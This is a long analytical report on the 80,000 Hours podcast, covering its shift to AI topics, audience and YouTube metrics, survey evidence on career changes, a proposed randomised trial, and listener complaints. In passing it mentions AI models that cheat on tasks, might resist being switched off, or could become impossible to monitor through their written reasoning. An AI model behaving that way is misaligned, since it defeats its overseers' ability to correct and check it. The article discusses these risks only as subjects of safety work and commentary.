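When Wiblin told Karnofsky that he and others felt burned by OpenAI's broken promises, Karnofsky said nobody should trust a company because of one promise or one clever governance rule. He said people could instead look at everything the company had done compared with its competitors, or trust no AI company and work elsewhere. He also wouldn't commit in advance to pausing when a model reached a certain level of ability, because he would first want to know whether the model seemed malign and whether a pause would persuade anyone else to act.

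By autumn 2026, Wiblin was asking AI company staff to reconsider their jobs. He said that helping to make models more capable looked worse than before, especially if it hastened the point when AI could improve itself without people, and that purely commercial work needed less help. He asked staff to find work, inside or outside their company, that would delay this point or make it less dangerous, and he saw a big new opportunity in helping to slow the whole industry down. He also wanted more people inside the companies to speak up.

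Employees who speak up may be punished for it. Wiblin said that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers on weak or nonexistent evidence, and that Google DeepMind had staff sign contracts that barred them for life from criticising Google. If so, anyone who joins a company to inform the public has reason to read the contract first.

On this advice, the role matters more than the company. Karnofsky's case is strongest for people who would secure models against theft or study how they cheat, and much weaker for people whose job would be improving a product.

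### From an episode to a job

A hospital office manager, for example, might hear Todd say that AI organisations need people like her. She could follow the link in the episode notes to a three-month guide by Matt Beard, a career adviser at 80,000 Hours, do the reading, and then apply for a free advising call.

A listener who applies for advising has a fairly low chance of getting a call. In 2024, 80,000 Hours received 9,444 advising applications and held 1,317 calls, about one for every seven applications, compared with almost one for every three in 2020. These totals include podcast listeners as well as people who came through the website, an advert or a friend.

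People who got an advising call rated its usefulness at about six out of seven on average. Since then, the team has raised its bar for applicants and started contacting people it thinks could contribute to AI safety soon. A machine learning engineer may hear from an adviser without applying, while an office manager will have to apply and explain what she can offer.

If the advisers turn her down, she can still use the website. In late 2025, 80,000 Hours launched test versions of a portal that recommends jobs and tracks applications, and of a chatbot that gives career advice and helps people prepare for calls. She could also go straight from the episode to the job board, as Wiblin suggested to listeners during the Karnofsky interview.

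People clicked on the board's vacancies 961,519 times in 2024. 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who had found an opportunity through the board that year, and thought the true number could be up to three times as high. Even at the highest estimate, there were more than 2,000 clicks for each person who found an opportunity, though one person may click on dozens of jobs.

She will probably face a lot of competition. In a later survey, 45 organisations gave usable answers about where their best candidates came from, and the job board accounted for about a fifth of those candidates. It was also sending employers more weak applicants than in 2024. If an employer rejects her, she can return to Todd's question and ask what to do in the next three months to become a better candidate.

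## How many people listen?

The podcast probably reaches tens of thousands of people, a figure Lucia De Santis gave in an August 2026 post advertising jobs at 80,000 Hours. The organisation's reviews instead report hours of listening and numbers of subscribers. These are hard to convert into a number of listeners, because one fan can listen for a hundred hours a year and someone with two podcast apps can subscribe twice.

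| Year | Interviews released | Listening hours | Subscribers | Hours per subscriber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 128,881 | 32,369 | 4.0 |
| 2021 | 29 | 195,902 | 41,190 | 4.8 |
| 2022 | 33 | 275,194 | 60,738 | 4.5 |
| 2023 | 31 | 306,205 | 78,445 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 45 | 374,880 | 99,416 | 3.8 |

80,000 Hours published the interviews, hours and subscribers in its review of 2023 to mid-2025. The last column divides the hours by the subscribers.

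Listening time and subscribers roughly tripled in four years. The biggest jump in subscribers, 47%, came in 2022, when 80,000 Hours set up its first marketing team and spent some of the marketing budget on promoting the podcast. It's hard to know how many of the new subscribers would have found the show anyway.

### What the numbers count

80,000 Hours describes its estimate of the hours as its current best guess. The estimate includes watching as well as listening and covers all the organisation's podcast feeds, so some of the hours belong to *80k After Hours* or to the collections of old episodes. The organisation has also changed how it tracks some of its figures, so those in its older reviews may not match these. The total may also include time when an episode was playing but the listener was asleep or not paying attention.

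The subscriber count covers only the original feed, on Apple Podcasts, Spotify and YouTube. Anyone who follows the show on two of these presumably counts twice. The count leaves out people who use other apps, listen on the website, or only read the hosts' Substack posts, which 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026) lists alongside the explainers. It also includes people who have lost interest, because few people bother to cancel a free subscription.

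The number of interviews is also uncertain. 80,000 Hours counts 45 for 2024, while Luisa Rodriguez gives a figure of about 38 main episodes. The higher figure may include reruns or unnumbered releases.

Podcasters often quote download counts, which make an audience look much larger than it is. Wiblin has warned that downloads include bots, people who stop listening after a few seconds, and episodes that an app fetches automatically but nobody hears. He called download counts "massive overestimates" of how many people had listened to, say, half an episode.

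Wiblin's own figures show how much downloads can overstate listening. In 2018 the show had 517,100 downloads and plays, and the average episode lasted just under two hours. If people had listened to every episode in full, that would have come to about a million hours. Yet the organisation estimated only 128,881 hours of listening for 2020, when the audience was presumably larger. On that comparison, the average download in 2018 led to at most about 15 minutes of listening. Wiblin thought the exaggeration was probably fairly constant from year to year, so downloads could still show whether the audience was growing.

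### Four hours a year each

The 2024 total is equivalent to about 43 people listening nonstop all year. Per subscriber, it is just under four hours, the length of one long interview.

Few subscribers are likely to be close to that average. Regular listeners hear far more than four hours a year, so many other subscribers must hear little or nothing. If 30,000 people actually listened in 2024, they averaged about twelve and a half hours each, or roughly four interviews; if 90,000 did, they averaged just over four hours. De Santis's "tens of thousands" is consistent with either audience size.

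Average listening per subscriber fell by about a fifth between 2021 and 2024. Newer subscribers may listen less than the early ones did, or people who lost interest years ago may still be on the list. The totals aren't detailed enough to separate these explanations, but they suggest that the active audience grew less than the number of subscribers.

The podcast accounted for about 65% of 80,000 Hours' 578,733 engagement hours in 2024. Engagement hours are the organisation's estimate of the time people spend on its website, podcast, videos, books and audio articles. They leave out the job board, advising and most of the time that comes from paid marketing.

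People spent only 157,239 hours reading the website that year, which is less than a minute and a half per visit. Measuring by time favors long interviews. Someone who half-listens to a four-hour interview adds 24 times as much time as someone who reads an article in ten minutes and applies for a job.

### Most of the growth came from YouTube

YouTube accounted for 20% of the podcast's engagement time in 2024, or about 75,000 hours. Total engagement time grew by about 69,000 hours from 2023 to 2024, so video explains roughly all of the growth. This fits with 80,000 Hours' statement that engagement on audio platforms such as Spotify and Apple stayed mostly flat. The podcast switched to video-first interviews only late in 2024.

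By June 2025, YouTube's share had reached 64%. This compares one month with a whole year, and June was exceptional. 80,000 Hours reported that the podcast beat its monthly record by 43% in March and again by 59% in June.

A rough calculation from those percentages suggests that, at least up to June, the video viewers were mostly an addition to the audio audience rather than listeners who had moved to YouTube. An average month in 2024 had about 31,000 hours, so the old record must have been at least that high. If June's 59% came on top of March's 43%, June had at least 71,000 hours. At least 25,000 of them were outside YouTube, about the same as in an average month of 2024.

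80,000 Hours also gave an annualised figure of 560,000 hours for 2025, as of June. This appears to be a projection from the first half of the year, because multiplying June's hours by twelve would give a higher figure. It is about 49% above the 2024 total and would mean 64 people listening or watching at any moment.

80,000 Hours said the increase on YouTube might be less exciting than growth elsewhere, because the audience there "may be less engaged". That is plausible, since YouTube shows videos to people who have never heard of the channel, whereas podcast listeners usually have to choose a show. But a show needs new people to grow, and 80,000 Hours gave no figures for how long viewers stayed or how many came back.

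Subscribers kept increasing too, and *Changes to the 80k podcast* put them at about 127,000 in November 2025, 28% more than the 2024 figure.

80,000 Hours reports figures for the whole of 2025 in the key metrics section of its half-year update for the end of that year. It says it had cut back on marketing aimed at newsletter subscribers, which slowed the newsletter's growth and reduced visits to the website. 80,000 Hours now aims to publish an update every six months, but its *Organisational reviews* still listed nothing for 2026 in early September, so there was no official total yet for the months when the explainers began and two new hosts joined.

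### One video with more hours than five years of the podcast

The podcast's audience spent about 1.28 million hours on it from 2020 to 2024, less than viewers spent on a single film from the YouTube channel *AI in Context*. That film, *AI 2027*, had 8.9 million views and about 1.4 million watch hours by late December 2025, according to *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025). Chana Messinger, who runs the video team, had expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views.

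The film also reduced the podcast's share of 80,000 Hours' engagement, so the 65% figure was out of date within months. By its 2025 review, the organisation already had more than twice as many engagement hours for the year as in all of 2024, mostly because of video. Even a full year of the podcast at its mid-2025 rate would have been less than half of that total.

Messinger puts the film's cost at about $160,000, or $0.11 for each hour people watched. About $50,000 of this went on direct costs such as the crew and studio. The rest is her estimate for about 450 hours of staff time, which works out to nearly $250 an hour, so she doesn't seem to have undervalued that time.

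80,000 Hours also promoted the film in a newsletter to 500,000 people, and that help is harder to price. It had spent years and a good deal of marketing money building the list. A new channel without one might have paid more for its first viewers, although Messinger says people clicked on the film at a higher rate once YouTube began finding viewers itself.

The second film shows how much the cost can vary. It was about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and it cost about $174,000. It had been online for three months less than the first film and had 2.7 million views and 419,000 watch hours. Messinger puts the cost at $0.39 per watch hour, but her totals give about $0.42. She used AI to draft parts of the post and warned that some mistakes might remain.

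### What is an hour worth?

The average view of the *AI 2027* film lasted about nine and a half minutes, so the total of 1.4 million hours comes mostly from a very large number of short views, many of them by people who may never watch anything else from 80,000 Hours. Someone who finishes a podcast interview has spent two to four hours on one subject. Messinger also had the impression that watch time was lower on her channel than on 80,000 Hours' main one. She presumably meant the time each viewer spent, since her channel's total was very large.

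She estimated that an hour of watching might be worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. Viewers are much less likely than readers to be the people the organisation wants to reach, and they are probably less absorbed. But most of them would never have come across 80,000 Hours otherwise, which makes each hour more valuable. The range is wide because the value is so uncertain, and she said the team lacked good data on who was watching.

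80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million over two and a half years on social media adverts and YouTube sponsorships, and the results mostly met or beat its expectations. But in 2025 it looked at who the adverts were attracting and decided they weren't bringing in particularly promising people as cheaply as it wanted. It planned to cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million.

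The podcast is aimed at a narrower audience than the films. In *Open positions to grow our podcast team* (2025), 80,000 Hours said it wanted episodes to influence how "the people building and governing transformative AI" think about doing it safely. There are not many such people. If a few hundred of them listen regularly, their hours could matter more than those of a million casual viewers but would barely add to the total. De Santis says the team regularly hears from listeners in government and at leading AI companies, but she doesn't say how many there are.

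The podcast's cost per hour is unknown, because the review gives costs only for 80,000 Hours as a whole. Dividing the organisation's $10.4 million for 2024 by its engagement hours gives about $18 an hour. That isn't a fair estimate of the podcast's cost, because the money also paid for advising, headhunting and the job board, and the total excludes the hours people spend on those.

Still, an invented figure can illustrate how much the comparison depends on what an hour of the *AI 2027* film is worth. Suppose the podcast took a tenth of the 2024 budget. Each hour of listening would then have cost about $2.80, roughly 25 times as much as an hour of viewing the film. Suppose also that a podcast hour is worth about the same as an hour on the website. At the end of Messinger's range most generous to the film, three hours of it would do as much good as one hour of the podcast, so the film would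 be much better value. At the other end, it would take 300 hours of the film, and the podcast would be much better value.

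## Does listening change people's careers?

Some listeners have changed jobs partly because of the podcast, but nobody has measured how many would have changed jobs without it. Most of the evidence comes from surveys of people who were already working in or near AI safety or involved in effective altruism, many of whom name the podcast as an influence.

In the behind-the-scenes interview that 80,000 Hours released in 2022, Wiblin said he hoped the show was leading some listeners to change jobs, study something else or start going to conferences. He didn't have the numbers to hand but thought a fair few had done so, "often in concert with something else" such as the 80,000 Hours website or friends in effective altruism.

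Tens of thousands of people had spent many hours hearing the hosts compare problems and weigh up decisions, and Wiblin guessed that this also changed how they thought and how they approached their work, politics and conversations. He thought this effect might matter more than the job changes, though he admitted it was hard to substantiate.

Harris was more confident about careers. He said a lot of people had changed theirs "directly just from listening to the podcast". But he also described a much slower process, in which someone listens for fun for a couple of years, has to choose a job, and only then notices that their view of the world has changed. That person might struggle to name an episode that changed it.

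Aaron Bergman, one of the student interviewers, said he mostly listened to the podcast for entertainment, and that its attitude had "infected my brain in a good way". He was also starting an effective altruism group at the time, so the podcast was not his only influence.

80,000 Hours tracks placements from its job board and headhunting. For the podcast, its review of 2023 to mid-2025 gives only output and audience figures, which don't show what listeners did afterwards.

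### What 45% means

The podcast team's main evidence is a 2023 survey in which Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, asked people what had interested them in working on global catastrophic risks, such as AI and engineered pandemics. When Michelle Hutchinson announced the podcast's expansion in November 2025, she said that 80,000 Hours was a leading influence in the survey. Of the people who said 80,000 Hours had influenced them significantly, 45% said the podcast was an important part of that influence.

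The 45% is a share of the respondents who credited 80,000 Hours, not of everyone who took the survey. For example, if 60 of 200 respondents credited 80,000 Hours, then 27 people, or 13.5% of the sample, credited the podcast. If 120 did, the podcast's share would be 54 people, or 27% of the sample. Hutchinson didn't say what share of respondents credited 80,000 Hours, and there seems to be no public report of the 2023 survey.

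The 27 people in the example could also have credited the website, an adviser or a friend. Perhaps 22 of them would have ended up in the same work anyway, a little later or by another route. The podcast would then have led only five people, or 2.5% of the sample, into work they would not otherwise have done, even though all 27 answered honestly.

Even so, 45% is a high share for one of several programmes. It suggests the podcast is an important part of what 80,000 Hours does for the people it influences most, however many of them there are.

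*The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a member of the Coefficient Giving team that funds efforts to bring people into the field, draws more broadly on the funder's surveys to argue that such efforts have had "large and predictable effects" on people who now work on AI safety. 80,000 Hours is one of the team's grantees. The team has good reason to want accurate surveys, since it uses them to decide where to spend money, but good results also reflect well on its past grants.

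### Open Philanthropy's survey of 2020

Open Philanthropy did publish much of an earlier survey. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose lists 80,000 Hours among the influences that did best however the question was asked, along with others such as university groups and Peter Singer's writings.

The survey's sample was small and carefully chosen. Open Philanthropy asked its advisers to suggest people with especially promising careers, mostly in work meant to protect the long-term future. It invited 242 of these people, offered each $200, and got 217 replies. Many respondents probably spent about three hours on the survey.

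Respondents first answered an open question about what in their lives had most increased the good they expected to do, and picked their top four answers. Later they saw a list of 34 organisations, writers, groups and websites, rated how much each had helped or hindered them, and chose the three that had helped most.

Open Philanthropy ranked first or second when respondents saw its name on a list of influences, but only 13th or 15th when they had to name influences themselves. It told readers to mostly ignore its own ranking, because respondents knew who was asking and may have credited it for funding other items on the list. 80,000 Hours ranked high both ways, which makes its result more believable.

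Respondents were not very consistent, either. Open Philanthropy looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about a fifth had named one organisation, work or group among the most important factors in their lives, then chose a different one instead when they saw the list. This isn't surprising, since they had to remember years of their lives and guess how things might otherwise have gone.

Influences of this kind, along with particular people, made up only about 38% of the answers to the open question. The rest included supportive families and a naturally open mind. About half of all answers had no clear connection with effective altruism, even though all the respondents knew the survey was about it.

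The published results have no separate figure for the podcast, but it can't have caused much of the effect. Rose thinks most of the effects in the survey happened between 2015 and 2018. On average, respondents had first heard of effective altruism or similar ideas in 2015. The podcast began in June 2017, several years after the website and the advising.

A figure for the podcast would still have depended on how credit was assigned. When a respondent named 80,000 Hours' coaching, Open Philanthropy gave half the credit to the organisation and half to the coach. A listener who moved into AI safety after hearing Paul Christiano in 2018 might reasonably name Christiano, Wiblin, the podcast or 80,000 Hours, and each answer would give a different figure.

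### The EA Survey

The research group Rethink Priorities runs a much larger survey, open to anyone involved in effective altruism. According to Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, one part of the 2024 results is based on responses from roughly 1,850 people.

80,000 Hours highlights two of those results. 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours had been important for getting involved in effective altruism, more than chose any other factor. 34% included it among the largest influences on their ability to do good, second only to personal contacts. The first figure was almost the same in *EA Survey 2022*, at 58%.

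Neither figure covers the podcast alone or measures job changes. Someone can get involved in effective altruism by giving a tenth of their salary to malaria charities without changing jobs. Arden Koehler has said that 80,000 Hours never set out to grow the movement, but sometimes uses the movement's growth as a rough measure of success because data on careers is hard to collect directly.

The 2024 survey does have figures for the podcast on the question about doing good. 15.3% of men, 10% of women, and 7.6% of people who were non-binary or preferred to describe their gender themselves chose it. Since most respondents were men, the overall share must have been about 13% or 14%. The 13.5% in the example above is close to this only by chance, because the 60 people in that example were invented.

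Hutchinson said the podcast did about as well on this question as EA Global, the movement's main conference. That seems right for EA Global alone, but 22.9% of people chose either EA Global or one of the smaller EAGx conferences, so the conferences together were well ahead of the podcast.

In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 20.6% of respondents put the podcast among the largest influences on their ability to do good, and 37.1% put the 80,000 Hours website there. The podcast's lower figure in 2024 doesn't show that it had become less influential, because the 2020 question had no time limit and the 2024 question covered only the previous 12 months. Someone whose career changed because of an episode in 2018 could have chosen the podcast in the first survey and correctly left it out of the second.

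The survey overstates 80,000 Hours' influence somewhat, because 80,000 Hours referred some of the respondents. According to Rethink Priorities' *Demographics*, 465 people, or 22.6% of the 2020 sample, arrived through a link from 80,000 Hours. When Rethink Priorities excluded such referrals in 2024, the share of respondents who called 80,000 Hours important for getting involved fell from 59% to 53%. The bias therefore seems fairly modest for 80,000 Hours as a whole, but it could be larger for the podcast if many of the people referred were fans of the show.

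Using the survey to compare listeners with other people raises another problem. Respondents rate their own involvement in effective altruism on a five-point scale, which lists subscribing to The 80,000 Hours Podcast as an example of moderate involvement. This wording alone will tend to make listeners look more involved than other people.

In 2020, 9.6% of respondents said 80,000 Hours had had a negative effect on their involvement in the movement. Only personal contacts were named more often. Rethink Priorities thinks both were named so often probably because so many people had come across them. People who were put off altogether would be unlikely to fill in the survey.

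### Plans, jobs and success stories

80,000 Hours has also surveyed its own users. In the 2022 survey, 61% of respondents considered it the most influential effective altruism resource for their careers, but 59% said the Centre for Effective Altruism had influenced their career plans too. At least a fifth of respondents must have given both answers, and they would be counted twice if each organisation counted them as its own successes.

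These answers also come from people who chose to use 80,000 Hours and were willing to fill in its survey, so one would expect high scores.

For years the organisation also counted plan changes, meaning shifts in people's career plans that they attributed at least partly to 80,000 Hours. By 2022 it was using set criteria to decide which changes qualified. Even a good count can include people who don't follow through, such as a student who plans to work on AI policy and then becomes a management consultant. "At least partly" also covers both people who would never otherwise have heard of the field and people who were already applying for jobs in it. And staff have to judge how valuable each change was, usually long before anyone can know.

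In the 2022 survey, more than a quarter of the people who had found 80,000 Hours in 2021 or 2022, and whose changes met the criteria, said its 2017 career guide had influenced them, even though the organisation had stopped prioritising the guide in 2019. The guide also came up more often in the changes that looked more impressive. Old podcast episodes are still online and might also continue to influence people, which a count of what new episodes achieve would miss.

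A success story about one person can show how an episode led to a job if it includes what the person had planned to do, what they heard and what else they were reading at the time. It can't show how often this happens, because nobody writes about the listeners who did nothing. A story can also stop looking like a success, as Sam Bankman-Fried's did when FTX collapsed. He got his advice well before the podcast began, but a career inspired by an episode today could turn out the same way.

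In the discussion of the *EA meta funding landscape report*, one critic agreed that 80,000 Hours had had a tremendous influence on the effective altruism community, but said that "influence is not impact". The critic had friends who had left very promising careers after hearing that they could do even more good in AI safety. Someone who doesn't share 80,000 Hours' view of AI would see each of those moves as a loss, so the organisation's case studies wouldn't persuade them. The critic also reported another common complaint, that 80,000 Hours has probably done more than any other organisation to bring people from effective altruism into work that makes AI more capable.

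Even if more surveys of the same kind showed that the podcast had moved a thousand people into AI jobs, people would still disagree about whether that made the world better. They would disagree partly about how dangerous AI is and partly about what those thousand people do at work.

### Would they have got there anyway?

Almost everyone in these surveys had already joined the movement or the field. Rose says the 2020 results mostly cover success stories and reveal very little about people who began pursuing this kind of work and then gave up. If an episode persuaded ten people to quit their jobs and only two found work in AI safety, those two might well get an invitation to the next survey, but the other eight almost certainly wouldn't.

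People's memories can make the podcast's influence look smaller or larger than it was. In another part of its report, on when people wished they had first heard about effective altruism, Open Philanthropy warns that people may overestimate how much their younger selves agreed with their current views. A listener whom the podcast persuaded to worry about AI in 2019 may now believe they always worried about it, and so give the podcast too little credit. Another may remember one interview but forget the flatmate who had been making the same argument for a year, and so give the podcast too much.

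When people first heard the podcast also matters. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* describes the podcast, along with the *AI in Context* channel and the *AI 2027* scenario, as "often someone's first introduction to the topic", but gives no figures. If so, questions about the largest influence may understate the podcast's role, because by the time people have a job, they may be more likely to remember the adviser who went through their options or the manager who hired them. But people introduced to the topic by the podcast might have heard about AI's risks anyway, since anyone curious about AI now has plenty of other ways to learn about them.

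All of these surveys predate the 2025 strategy, and the influences they record are older still. 80,000 Hours staff have estimated that people take about two years on average to make an important career change after discovering the organisation. A person who had changed careers by 2023 may well have been listening in 2021, when few new episodes were about AI. The good results therefore reflect a show that covered many problems. The current show might move more people into AI safety because it covers little else, or it might move fewer if episodes on topics such as fish and voting reform used to attract listeners who later became interested in AI.

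### How to find out

80,000 Hours could test whether its podcast changes people's careers by encouraging a random half of some group to listen. It can't stop a random half of the public from listening, because the podcast is free. The people it turns down for career advice would suit this test well, since they have already said they want to change what they do and it has their email addresses. In 2024 it received about 8,000 more applications for advice than it held calls.

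80,000 Hours would first ask these people what job they expected to have in two years, so that they wouldn't have to recall it later. A randomly chosen half would then get an email recommending three episodes suited to their background, with a couple of reminders. The other half would get emails of the same length without the recommendations. Two or three years later, researchers who didn't know which emails each person had received would find out what work they were doing.

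The researchers would have to compare everyone who was sent the recommendations, including people who ignored the emails, with everyone who wasn't. Comparing listeners with non-listeners would bias the results, because people who listen to a four-hour interview are probably keener to begin with.

Suppose each half has 4,000 people. After two years, 400 people in the group without the episodes and 480 in the group with them have moved into AI safety. Chance alone would usually produce a gap of no more than about 50, so a gap of 80 would be decent evidence of an effect. If the emails had got an extra 1,200 people to listen, the podcast would have changed the careers of about one in 15 of them, assuming the emails affected careers only by getting people to listen.

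If listening changed the careers of only one in 50 people, the gap would be 24 people, too few for the researchers to distinguish from chance. To detect an effect that small, they would need several years of applicants or a better way of getting people to listen, and most people would have to reply at the end. Open Philanthropy paid people $200 each to reply and heard back from about 90% of those it invited, but many of them already knew the funder, and paying 8,000 people that much would cost $1.6 million. Looking up people's jobs on public profiles would be much cheaper.

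The researchers could learn whether the career moves did any good by asking employers how much worse their second-choice candidate would have been. If a listener took a job that an equally good person would otherwise have filled, the podcast changed the listener's career but did little for the field. Employers may not answer frankly about someone they have just hired, but they could rank their finalists before the job begins.

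The same experiment could test a small part of Wiblin's other claim. He hoped more people would be able to repeat important ideas "somewhat faithfully" instead of dismissing a one-sentence version. Researchers could ask both groups to explain why an AI might resist being switched off and to give the best objection. Someone who didn't know which participants had received the episodes could then mark the answers.

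Hearing three recommended episodes is still very different from the years of casual listening that Harris described. To study long-term listening, 80,000 Hours could ask new subscribers about their career plans when they sign up, and again every year. Without a comparison group, this wouldn't show what they would have done without the podcast, but it would at least record their plans before they started listening.

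## Can a show about AI reach people who do not already care about it?

Matt Lerner used to send podcast episodes to friends who had no connection with effective altruism. In November 2025, in a comment on *Changes to the 80k podcast* on the EA Forum, he said he now did this much less. He said most people he knew were sick of hearing about AI, and the show no longer had anything for those who didn't want three hours of it. He thought many of them would happily have listened to three hours on vaccines, subscribed, and learned about AI later.

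He was also listening less himself. He considered AI critically important, but he thought about it plenty at work and listened to podcasts partly for entertainment. His comment scored 108 on the forum, against 79 for the announcement itself. Some users' votes count for more than others', so the scores don't show how many people voted, but many readers evidently thought he had a point.

### From dozens of recommendations to none

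One user, FJehn, had recommended the podcast to dozens of people over the years, but to nobody since it switched to AI. Another user, sn, worked in AI and was interested in safety, but found the AI episodes repetitive and also recommended the show less than before. Christoph Hartmann said he now recommended 80,000 Hours as a whole to fewer people, and always with a warning about its focus. Ozzie Gooen thought most non-technical discussion of AI went over the same questions with little progress, and urged the team to look for new subtopics instead of following each week's controversy.

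HillaryfromCanada had found the AI episodes compelling as part of a mix, but now felt overwhelmed by how many there were. The episodes this listener valued most included Karen Levy on development programmes, Rachel Glennerster on market incentives and Hugh White on American power. When someone asked whether other podcasts could fill the gap, Lerner said no. He said Dwarkesh Patel's show was mostly about AI, EconTalk was shorter and interested him less than it used to, and Rationally Speaking seemed to have ended.

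These people commented on a forum for effective altruists, and contented listeners had less reason to write. Their complaints therefore aren't evidence of what the wider audience did, and the show's subscriber numbers were still rising at the time. But they can reliably report their own behaviour, and four of them had cut back on recommending the show or the organisation. That is a real loss for a podcast, even if it gains other viewers through YouTube.

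They knew less about the people Lerner was worried about. Several already took AI seriously and could only report what their friends would or wouldn't listen to. Nobody described a friend who had started listening for the vaccine episodes and stayed for the ones on AI. HillaryfromCanada came closest to supporting Lerner's theory, since variety had apparently kept at least one person listening to the AI episodes.

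Lerner's route hasn't closed completely either. The old interviews are still online, so he could send a friend one on global health. If the friend subscribed, new episodes about AI would soon follow. But the friend would first see a description of the show that mentions only AI.

### Wiblin half agrees

Wiblin replied that he had already begun to worry that the show had become too narrow and repetitive that year, and that he would consider the comments when planning the next year. He also warned that the show probably wouldn't be as interesting to forum readers as it once was, because its strategy had changed.

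Lerner answered that forum readers weren't his main concern. He thought the show had become less interesting in general. If 80,000 Hours wanted to influence powerful people, he expected it to achieve most with those who weren't AI specialists or hadn't made up their minds. He couldn't imagine such people ever pressing play, and he worried that the show was "preaching to various existing choirs".

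In a fuller defence, Wiblin said a show could be less interesting and still do more good. He found the AI Policy Podcast, for example, much less interesting than his own show used to be, but thought it was very influential and probably beneficial. An interviewer can try to persuade doubters, but can also give useful material to people who are becoming persuaded for other reasons, or help those already working on AI to understand hard problems. He thought interviewers might reasonably choose different aims.

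He also said that people behave very differently on YouTube than on audio apps. An interview that repeats the standard points about AGI will bore someone like Lerner and add little for regular subscribers. But if it makes those points very well, YouTube may show it to people who have never heard them, and it may persuade some of those people.

Wiblin largely came to agree with Lerner. He said the show had moved too far from what people used to like about it, and that general interest mattered for the reason Lerner had given. He wanted more unexpected guests and points of view, and a wider range of topics.

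A show that equips people who are already persuaded depends on something else to persuade them. In 2026 the attack on Hugging Face seems to have persuaded some. In its update on the first half of the year, 80,000 Hours said it had since released a lot of material in response to rapid changes in public feeling about the attack and existential risk, including its most popular video monologue to date. Luisa Rodriguez opened her autumn explainer on slowing AI down by claiming that two-thirds of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. After the November elections, Wiblin called AI "maybe the fourth or fifth biggest driver" of the backlash that gave Democrats their victory.

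People who became worried about AI because of the news didn't need an episode on vaccines to lead them to the subject. This makes Wiblin's defence look better than it did in 2025, but the news rather than the podcast changed these people's minds, and they might have gone to many other shows for an explanation.

### Decision-makers before students

Michelle Hutchinson, who by then directed the podcast, wanted it to help people who make decisions about AI but have no background in the technology. When a commenter, Joey Bream, asked about university students, Hutchinson said the team was focusing on them less because they would take longer to reach jobs where they could use what they had heard. She acknowledged that students are unusually free to change direction and often keen to learn about different world views. The team already put short clips on Instagram but had done little on TikTok,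 partly because it didn't know the platform well.

This was a notable choice for an organisation that began as a student society. The choice, like Todd's advice to new graduates, depends on how soon transformative AI arrives.

The user sn doubted that a third host or more episodes would help, saying that people unsubscribe when a podcast starts to feel like spam. Hutchinson replied that most of the recent growth had come from YouTube, where few people seemed to find episodes through a subscription and releasing more than one a week seemed to do much less harm. She was also considering putting new hosts on separate feeds with a different format or audience, but the two hosts who joined in 2026 appeared on the main show.

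Another listener found two- to four-hour episodes hard to follow and suggested cutting them into 30- to 60-minute pieces. Hutchinson said the team was interested in experimenting with length and had started adding written summaries to the transcripts. The explainers, which began three months later and mostly run 10 to 25 minutes, suit newcomers much better than the interviews.

By autumn 2026 the episodes were aimed at very different people. In his appeal to AI company staff, Wiblin assumed that most listeners were already struggling to make things safer. He described eight ways the situation had changed for them, starting with the possibility that developers might soon be unable to monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out.

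Another episode started with the question a newcomer would ask, how today's chatbots could lead to human extinction. It returned to the argument that power helps with almost any goal, and added that people keep giving AI systems more responsibility because the systems are useful. An Anthropic engineer would learn little from this episode, while a newcomer would struggle with Wiblin's eight changes. YouTube viewers can watch one video and skip the other, but podcast subscribers get both.

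### The sceptics listeners asked for

Like JWS in the argument over the 2025 strategy, Yarrow Bouchard wanted guests who doubted that current methods would lead to AGI. Bouchard suggested François Chollet, Richard Sutton and Yann LeCun, as well as Jeff Hawkins of Numenta and the academic researcher Edan Meyer, who might be easier to get. Bouchard argued that even a host who was 95% sure such guests were wrong would benefit from working out why. People who talk only to those who agree with them forget which of their assumptions others don't share. To persuade doubters, hosts also have to show that they know the objections and can answer them.

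Hutchinson thanked Bouchard for the suggestions, but none of the five appears in 80,000 Hours' guest index from early July 2026, or in the episode lists that cover most of the months since.

At least two of them were giving interviews elsewhere. In Lightcone's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (March 2026), Chollet discussed his attempt to build intelligence from first principles instead of scaling up existing methods. Sutton appears with a former student in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. The two have founded a lab to build AI that keeps learning from its own experience, and they think training on synthetic data is "a big mistake". 80,000 Hours may have invited them and been turned down. But Wiblin had said years earlier that he looked for guests whose arguments he expected to find persuasive, which would tend to exclude the people Bouchard wanted.

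The show came closest with Toby Ord, whose 2025 interview Bouchard had praised for casting doubt on the trends many effective altruists rely on. Ord returned in August 2026 to discuss where forecasts of AGI go wrong. LeCun's view that AI has no survival instinct came up in the interview with Max Harms, but Harms himself described and answered it.

In April 2026, Wiblin also spent ten minutes of the show challenging the popular sceptical claim that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail. According to 80,000 Hours, he argued that the report behind the statistic used a tiny sample, set an absurd standard for success and ignored its own findings. That may well have been useful to people who had seen the figure in the news, though refuting a bad statistic is much easier than arguing with Sutton for three hours.

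### Wider subjects, familiar guests

Interviews take months to come out, so the episodes of early 2026 are a poor test of Wiblin's promise. He recorded the Harms interview the month before he made that promise. The table lists the episodes from later in the year that most widened the show's range. It is based on 80,000 Hours' own listings, including its TuneIn page for the summer episodes.

| Released in 2026 | Guest | Subject |
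|---|---|---|
| 24 March | Samuel Charap | How a ceasefire in Ukraine could lead to a bigger war |
| 7 April | 17 past guests | Global health and poverty |
| 8 July | Sneha Revanur | How activists helped pass AI safety laws |
| 14 July | Anton Leicht | How middle-sized powers can avoid losing out to AI |
| 21 July | Jasmine Sun | What the people building AI believe |
| 28 July | Spencer Greenberg | Staying sane while trying to save the world |
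| 6 August | Toby Ord | Where forecasts of AGI go wrong |
| Autumn | Katja Grace and Tom Davidson | Whether to fear AI or its owners more |
| Autumn | Simon Goldstein | Giving AI some legal rights |

Charap's interview was the clearest departure from AI. The global health episode brought back Levy and Glennerster, whom HillaryfromCanada had missed, and Hannah Ritchie, whom Lerner had missed. But it was a four-hour compilation of old interviews, so it offered little to anyone who had already heard them. Hutchinson had warned that there would be fewer new episodes of this kind, but she expected plenty more like those with Ajeya Cotra and Hugh White.

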